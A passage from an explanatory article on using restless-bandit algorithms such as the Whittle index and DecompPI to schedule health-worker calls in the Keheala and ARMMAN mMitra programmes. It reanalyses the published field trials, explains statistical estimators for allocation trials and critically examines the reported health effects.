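| Next-day bandit | 13.2 points | 35.2% | 92 |
| Whittle | 6.9 points | 12.2% | 70 |

The bandit found the patients who responded most the next day, but many of them would soon have resumed on their own. DecompPI's calls had a smaller immediate effect, but it lasted longer. DecompPI also called people much earlier in their treatment, so a lasting improvement had more days to add up. The comparison did not include a rule that simply gave priority to newer patients, so it is unclear how much of the saving a programme could get that way.

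The simulator predicted behaviour without calls well, but it was trained on only about 4,500 examples of calls, compared with 300,000 patient-days without one. It may also exaggerate how long the benefits of a call last. A patient's past confirmations were part of the state, so one extra confirmation after a call raised the simulated chance of confirming on later days. In the real records, some of that link must exist because reliable patients confirm often, just as differences between mothers can look like memory. If the simulator did exaggerate the lasting benefits, it favoured rules that plan ahead. Keheala's real aim is also to cure patients, and a patient who confirms by phone may not be cured.

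### Direct estimates against a model

DecompPI addresses the same problem as the Whittle rule, but doesn't require the planner to choose a small set of states, estimate the transition probabilities or check indexability. It does need a pilot in which calls were assigned almost at random among similar people. ARMMAN's records from weeks when a model chose the calls would not meet this condition.

Skipping the transition probabilities also makes the estimates noisier. Over 40 weeks without calls, the number of weeks in which A is engaged varies by about 7 by chance. If 70 women like her each got a call, and many others did not, the direct estimate of the gain would typically be off by 0.85 weeks, when the true gain is 1 week. The two-state model uses the same 70 calls to estimate just the uplift and estimates persistence from the many weeks without calls, so its typical error is about 0.2 weeks.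 However, if the model is wrong about persistence, more data will not correct the mistake, whereas the direct estimate keeps improving.

The intervention values also depend on how often the pilot made calls. An extra call is worth less in a pilot where patients soon get another call anyway than in a programme with a tighter budget. A planner who expands a programme without hiring more staff should therefore estimate the values again. The new records will come from calls to patients chosen by a rule, so the planner has to keep making some calls at random.

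## Testing an allocation rule in a field trial

In a simulation, researchers have to assume how well a call works. To learn how real women respond, ARMMAN and its research partners ran several trials in which they randomly assigned thousands of women to groups. They let a rule choose whom to call in one group and made no such calls in another.

### Why an ordinary comparison is weak

In a trial of an allocation rule, most of the treated group may never get a call, whereas in a drug trial everyone in the treated group is meant to take the drug. In ARMMAN's 2021 trial, only about 20 per cent of the treated group were called. The other 80 per cent listened as they would have anyway, but random variation in their listening still counts towards the group's total and can easily hide the effect of the calls.

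The shared budget also links the women's results. If the programme calls the 100 women with the highest indices, whether Meena gets a call depends on the indices of everyone else in her group. Standard statistical tests assume that each person's result is independent of the others', which isn't true here. The problem would disappear if the programme called every woman with an index above a set threshold, such as 0.5, but then it could not fix the number of calls in advance.

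Comparing the called women with the uncalled women in the same group would be worse, because the women a rule picks might have listened less than the others anyway.

### Three estimators

The *whole-group estimator* compares everyone in the treated group with everyone in the control group. With groups of equal size and K calls in total, the estimated effect of one call is

(total for the whole treated group − total for the whole control group) ÷ K.

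Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) recommend a *subgroup estimator*, which they adapted from work by the statisticians Kosuke Imai and Michael Lingzhi Li. The researchers also run the rule on the control group, without making any calls, to find the women it would have chosen. The estimate is then

(total for the women called − total for the control women the rule would have called) ÷ K.

Both formulas give the same answer on average, because the women the rule does not select are alike in the two groups. The subgroup estimator leaves these women out, which removes most of the noise.

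Here is an invented trial with five women in each group and two calls.

| Treated group: index | Engaged weeks | Control group: index | Engaged weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, called | 6 | 0.8, would be called | 4 |
| 0.7, called | 5 | 0.6, would be called | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 6 |

The treated group has 18 engaged weeks in total and the control group has 25, so the whole-group estimate is −3.5 weeks per call. It is negative only because the uncalled women in the control group happened to listen more. The subgroup estimate is (11 − 7) ÷ 2, or 2 weeks per call.

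Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, reduce the noise by reshuffling the women between groups on paper after the trial. If the treated woman with index 0.5 had swapped groups with the control woman with index 0.4, the same two women would have received calls, so we know how the trial would have turned out. The control woman with index 0.6 could also switch groups, since she would still rank below the two women called. The control woman with index 0.8 could not, because in the treated group she would have received the call that went to the woman with index 0.7, and nobody knows how either would then have listened.

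Seven women can therefore switch groups freely, and they average 4 engaged weeks. The reshuffling estimator uses this average for each of them. The treated total becomes 6 + 5 + 3 × 4 = 23, the control total becomes 4 + 4 × 4 = 20, and the estimate is 1.5 weeks per call.

As a larger example, suppose each group has 1,000 women, the programme makes 100 calls, each call adds one engaged week, and women's totals have a standard deviation of 3 weeks. The whole-group estimate then has a standard error of 1.34 weeks per call, so it often can't distinguish a useful call from a useless one. The subgroup estimate has a standard error of 0.42 weeks per call. The whole-group estimate would need ten times as many women and calls to be as precise.

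Boehmer and colleagues found gains of this size in simulated trials with 5,000 people per group, 20 per cent of whom received an intervention. In a simulation based on mMitra, the subgroup estimator narrowed the 95 per cent confidence interval (a range that should contain the true effect in 95 per cent of trials) from ±0.67 to ±0.22 engaged weeks per call. When interventions were very scarce, the whole-group intervals were up to eight times as wide as the subgroup intervals. The subgroup estimator can do worse than the whole-group estimator if people close to the cut-off have unusually high outcomes, but the researchers had to construct an artificial example to show this.

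They also proved that the subgroup intervals are valid for large groups and a single round of calls. In their main simulations, between 93.5 and 94.7 per cent of the intervals contained the true effect. Welch's test, a standard method, is also approximately valid and gives slightly wider intervals.

For calls spread over several weeks, the evidence comes from simulation rather than proof. The method also suits programmes that allow one call per woman. Once the rule has chosen a woman in the control group, she leaves the pool, so it doesn't matter that she never received the call. If she could be chosen again, the researchers would have to guess how she would have listened after the first call.

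Mate and colleagues prove that reshuffling gives the right answer on average and never increases the variance. In a trial lasting several weeks, a woman can switch groups only if the switch would leave every week's calls unchanged. In simulations based on tuberculosis records, reshuffling one trial was as good as averaging 2 to 13 separate trials. But the method gives only a single estimate, without a confidence interval. Boehmer and colleagues show that, for a single round of calls, reshuffling is close to a variant of their own method.

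### The bandit, rotation and no calls

Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 women at random into three nearly equal groups for a seven-week trial that began on 26 April 2021. In one group, the Whittle rule chose an average of 225 women a week for a service call. In the second, health workers made the same number of calls in order of enrolment. The programme did not initiate calls to the third group, but women in every group could request one. The health workers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

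The researchers counted *cumulative engagement drops*. For each week, they subtracted the number of women engaged that week from the number engaged at the start, then added up the weekly differences. A woman who was engaged at the start and then missed three weeks would contribute three drops.

The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The bandit prevented 622 of these, or 32.0 per cent (p = 0.044). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. Rotation prevented 101, or 5.2 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.740). The bandit group had 28.3 per cent fewer drops than the rotation group (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues count this difference as significant, although its p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

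Even the comparison with no calls is imprecise. The p-value of 0.044 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 20 to 1,240 drops prevented, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the estimate.

The two rules chose different women. In the first week, all the bandit's calls went to disengaged women from only four of the model's 40 groups. Rotation's calls went to women from 20 groups, and 64 per cent of those calls went to disengaged women. By week 7, 31.2 per cent of the disengaged women whom the bandit had chosen in week 1 were engaged, compared with 13.7 per cent of those chosen by rotation. Some of that difference may have arisen because the bandit picked women who were more likely to return anyway.

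A more serious problem is that the three groups started with different numbers of engaged women. The bandit group had 90 fewer in week 0 than the group without calls, and the drop measure subtracts each group's week 0 number again in each of the seven weeks. The last row of the table is calculated here from the published figures.

| | Bandit | Rotation | No calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged in week 0 | 3,571 | 3,647 | 3,661 |
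| Cumulative drops over seven weeks | 1,322 | 1,843 | 1,944 |
| Average number engaged, weeks 1 to 7 | 3,382 | 3,384 | 3,383 |

During the trial, the three groups had nearly the same number of engaged women. The bandit group had fewer drops in engagement because it started with fewer engaged women.

The women were assigned at random, so the bandit group's low start was due to chance. The group may have contained more women who rarely listen, in which case it would have stayed about 90 behind without calls, and the calls made up the difference. Or week 0 may have been a bad week for the group, in which case the gap would have closed without calls. Both probably contributed, which would put the best estimate between zero and 622. A regression that included each woman's starting state could have estimated how much of the gap would last, but the published regression adjusted only for registration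 data.

When Mate and colleagues applied reshuffling to this trial, the estimate rose from 622 to 815 drops prevented. This is some evidence of a real effect, because reshuffling should even out chance differences among the women nobody called. However, the new estimate has no confidence interval, and because it uses the same measure of drops, it may also depend on the unequal start.

### Two ways of training the bandit

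The next trial compared two versions of the Whittle rule, one with two-stage learning and one with decision-focused learning, which trains the model to produce better choices of whom to call. Verma and colleagues report randomly dividing 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000, this time checking that the groups started with similar engagement. Each version scheduled 300 calls a week for six weeks in its own group, and the third group received none.

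The group without calls had 1,765 cumulative drops. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 of them, about 31 per cent, and two-stage learning prevented 181, about 10 per cent. Each method used 1,800 calls, so the gains were 0.31 and 0.10 engaged weeks per call.

Under each rule, 60 per cent of the group received calls, a far larger share than ARMMAN could normally reach. Boehmer and colleagues explain that the whole-group estimator needs this many calls to detect any effect. But so many calls make a targeting rule look worse, because by the last week they have to go to women well down its list. With the subgroup estimator, a trial can make fewer calls and still measure their effect.

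Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed the trial with both estimators, with and without adjustment for registration data. None of the four analyses showed a clear benefit from two-stage learning across all 1,800 calls. The confidence interval for decision-focused learning had a lower end around zero in all four.

They then looked only at the women whom each rule called early. Under decision-focused learning, the calls had a clear positive effect on the women called in the first week, and also on those called in the first two, three, four or five weeks. With the adjustment, the early calls under two-stage learning were effective too. These results are consistent with both rules calling the most responsive women first. The five periods overlap, so their results are not independent confirmations. The first-week result is the most secure, because the proof for a single round of calls covers it.

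Following the women for 25 weeks instead of 10 made the estimates less precise but larger. For some groups of women, the lower end of the confidence interval rose by up to half. Boehmer and colleagues conclude that the effect of a call seems to last.

The evidence that decision-focused learning beats two-stage learning is weaker than it may look from the gap between 560 and 181. If the lower end of the interval for 560 is about zero, the standard error of that estimate is about 280 drops. The difference between the two called groups, 379 drops, would have a similar standard error. It is only about 1.3 times that error, so by this rough calculation it could be due to chance. The trial also had no rotation group, so it cannot show whether either version did better than a simple rule.

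### A first attempt to measure health

More listening is useful to ARMMAN only if mothers act on the advice, and there was some reason to hope they would. An earlier randomised trial by Riddhi Doshi and ARMMAN's founder, Aparna Hegde, had linked mMitra's messages to better knowledge of infant care and higher birth weights. But that trial tested the messages themselves, not the small amount of extra listening that a service call adds.

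In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) followed 60,464 women who enrolled between August and November 2022. They used decision-focused learning to schedule about 1,000 calls a week for 13 weeks, with at most one call per woman. Between September and November 2023, interviewers tried to survey 6,448 women with low education, low income or no phone of their own. The survey had 20 questions about health and the programme, and 3,376 women answered.

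Among survey respondents, women chosen for a call listened to the next 12 messages for an average of 7.4 seconds longer per message than the women in the control group whom the rule would have chosen. The confidence interval is about 4 to 11 seconds, so this is much stronger evidence of an effect on listening than the 2021 trial provides.

The survey results were less clear. The main analysis used 218 women who had moved into a higher quarter of the listening ranking after their call, and paired each with a similar woman from the control group. The women who were called had a higher total score, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Selecting women this way also biased the comparison in favour of the calls, because a woman whose listening rises may be doing better for reasons unrelated to the call, and the control women did not have to show any rise. When the analysis included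 every pair, the differences were much smaller.

Dasgupta and colleagues blamed small samples and noisy answers, and planned a new trial with clearer questions.

### The 2024 health trial

The new trial covered 34,453 women who enrolled between October and December 2023, in three monthly cohorts. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split each cohort into two halves matched on stage of pregnancy and recent listening. Between February and April 2024, decision-focused learning selected women in one half for a single service call. It also selected women in the other half, but nobody called them. Everyone kept receiving the recorded messages.

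Listening improved again among the called women, rising by 3.6 per cent from the eight weeks before the call to the eight weeks after, while it fell by 8.5 per cent among the control women on the list.

From June to October, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in asked about health knowledge and behaviour. They included only women who had given birth after the date of the call. The number of women fell at each step.

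| | Call group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the rule | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the service call | 3,469 | no call made |
| Gave birth after the call date | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

The paper's text gives a total of about 12,000 calls, which cannot be right if the rule chose 4,495 women for one call each. The preliminary trial involved about 12,000 calls, so the figure may have been copied from there by mistake.

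The researchers then paired women from the two groups whose Whittle indices differed by less than 0.01. The table shows the three results they highlight, from the October and November cohorts, and three related results.

| Answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
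| Baby weighed 2.5 (kg) or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.993 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three highlighted results as statistically significant improvements in health knowledge and behaviour, but there are several reasons to be more cautious.

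The researchers treat the birth-weight result as a sign that more mothers knew their baby's weight, but almost every mother in both groups knew it. The scoring counted an answer as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, the usual threshold for low birth weight, so the result reflects the babies' health rather than the mothers' knowledge. Taken literally, it means that one phone call cut the share of babies under this threshold from about 23 to 16 per cent. That would be a remarkable effect, and nothing in the survey explains how it came about, since the two groups took the same amounts of iron and calcium during pregnancy.

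The published tables compare the groups on 22 questions. Even if the calls had no effect on any of them, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05. A *Bonferroni correction* allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 22 = 0.0023. None of the three results has a p-value below that threshold. If the questions were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.008 would be about 16 per cent. The women who were called scored higher on 15 of the 22 questions, but most of the differences were tiny.

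This correction is strict and may hide real effects when a survey covers many topics. The best solution would have been to name one or two main questions before the trial. Calcium and iron supplements after birth would have been sensible choices, because health workers seldom advise women about them at that stage. The supplement results are worth testing again but are not conclusive.

The highlighted results leave out the women who enrolled in December, more than a third of the total. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in that cohort. They point out that these women listened more even without calls, and that the messages repeat important advice, so extra listening may have taught them little. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. If calls help only women who listen little, the effect should also be larger among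 those women within each cohort, which the researchers could check with the same data.

The survey comparison included women in the call group only if they had answered the service call. About 23 per cent of the women chosen for a call did not answer it, but women in the control group who would not have answered were still eligible. Women who answer calls from health workers may be more likely to take supplements, whether or not the call helps.

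Dasgupta and colleagues excluded the women who did not answer because including them had diluted the effect in the preliminary trial. They argue that pairing women by Whittle index keeps the comparison fair, since the index reflects the characteristics that are important in the model. But the index predicts how much a call would increase listening, so two women with the same index can still differ in how often they pick up the phone or how well they look after their health.

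Suppose the calls had no effect and 23 per cent of the surveyed control women would have missed a service call. The filter alone would then explain the calcium result only if about 4 per cent of those women were taking calcium, compared with 31 per cent of the others. A gap that large is unlikely, especially since everyone surveyed had answered at least the interviewer's call. For birth weight, the figures would be 53 and 84 per cent. The filter could therefore explain part of the differences, but probably not all.

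A safer method is to survey everyone on both lists, whether or not they answered the service call, and compare the two lists. Dividing the difference by 0.77, the share who answered the call, estimates the effect on those who answered. This corrects for the dilution without identifying which control women would have answered, although women who don't respond to the survey can still distort the result.

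The trial compared calls scheduled by the bandit with no calls at all. Even if all the health results were real, they might have come from the conversations with health workers rather than from the bandit's choice of which women to call. Calling women in rotation might have worked just as well.

Dasgupta and colleagues reply that they aimed to measure the effect on health, and that earlier trials had already shown the value of the bandit's choices. But the only field comparison between a bandit and rotation is the 2021 trial, where the difference had a p-value of 0.098 and depended on the unequal start. That trial also measured only listening, and the women whose listening improves most after a call are not necessarily those whose health improves most. A third group called in rotation would have tested whether the bandit's choices improve health more than rotation does. The trial would have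 needed many more women, though, because the difference between two calling rules is smaller than the difference between calls and no calls.

### SAHELI in use

Verma and colleagues report that SAHELI benefited more than 350,000 mothers between its launch in April 2022 and the end of the joint project in summer 2025. This figure probably counts everyone the system considered, because at 1,000 calls a week, health workers would have made about 170,000 calls in that time, too few to reach every one of those mothers. In 2023, the team expected to reach a million mothers by the end of that year.

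The weekly routine was largely automatic, as Verma and colleagues describe.

1. ARMMAN's database receives newcomers' registration details from the health workers and listening records from the phone company.
2. At the start of the week, a scheduled program on Google's cloud service reads an anonymised copy of the data.
3. It removes long-inactive women, assigns newcomers to groups and updates each woman's state.
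4. It looks up the index for each woman's group and state, ranks the women and sends the top of the list back to ARMMAN's database.
5. A mobile app divides the list at random among the health workers, according to how many hours each has available.

The program ran on six virtual processors with 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop. ARMMAN later replaced the original two-stage model with one trained by decision-focused learning. The most awkward failures had little to do with bandits. Once, the calls turned out badly because ARMMAN had changed the format of its stored data and the program misread it.

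To test SAHELI in use, Verma and colleagues followed 5,000 women for 12 weeks and compared them with an equally large group who received no calls. The SAHELI group had 30.5 per cent fewer engagement drops, or about 300 extra engaged weeks. Its members also listened to 60,000 more seconds of messages (about 17 hours), or 12 seconds per woman.

The team also interviewed health workers and watched them at work for about 90 hours. Some said their conversations had improved because they knew the women on the list especially needed a call. If so, part of SAHELI's benefit may have come from how health workers approached the calls, an effect that a simulation of the Whittle rule would not include.

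It is not clear whether ARMMAN still uses a bandit to schedule service calls. ARMMAN's quarterly report for October to December 2025 does not mention SAHELI, and it lists 3 million mMitra women as reached "in previous years". The report describes a programme in Mumbai and Pune, called MaMitra or mMitra, that identifies women with high-risk pregnancies at registration and follow-up. These women receive extra messages about their conditions. In Mumbai, a chatbot also answers questions on WhatsApp, and human experts review the difficult ones.

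This programme reached 10,575 pregnant women and mothers in those three months, while mMitra had about 20,000 new enrolments a month in 2023. If ARMMAN could still make 1,000 service calls a week, it could call every new woman in this programme once and would only have to decide when.
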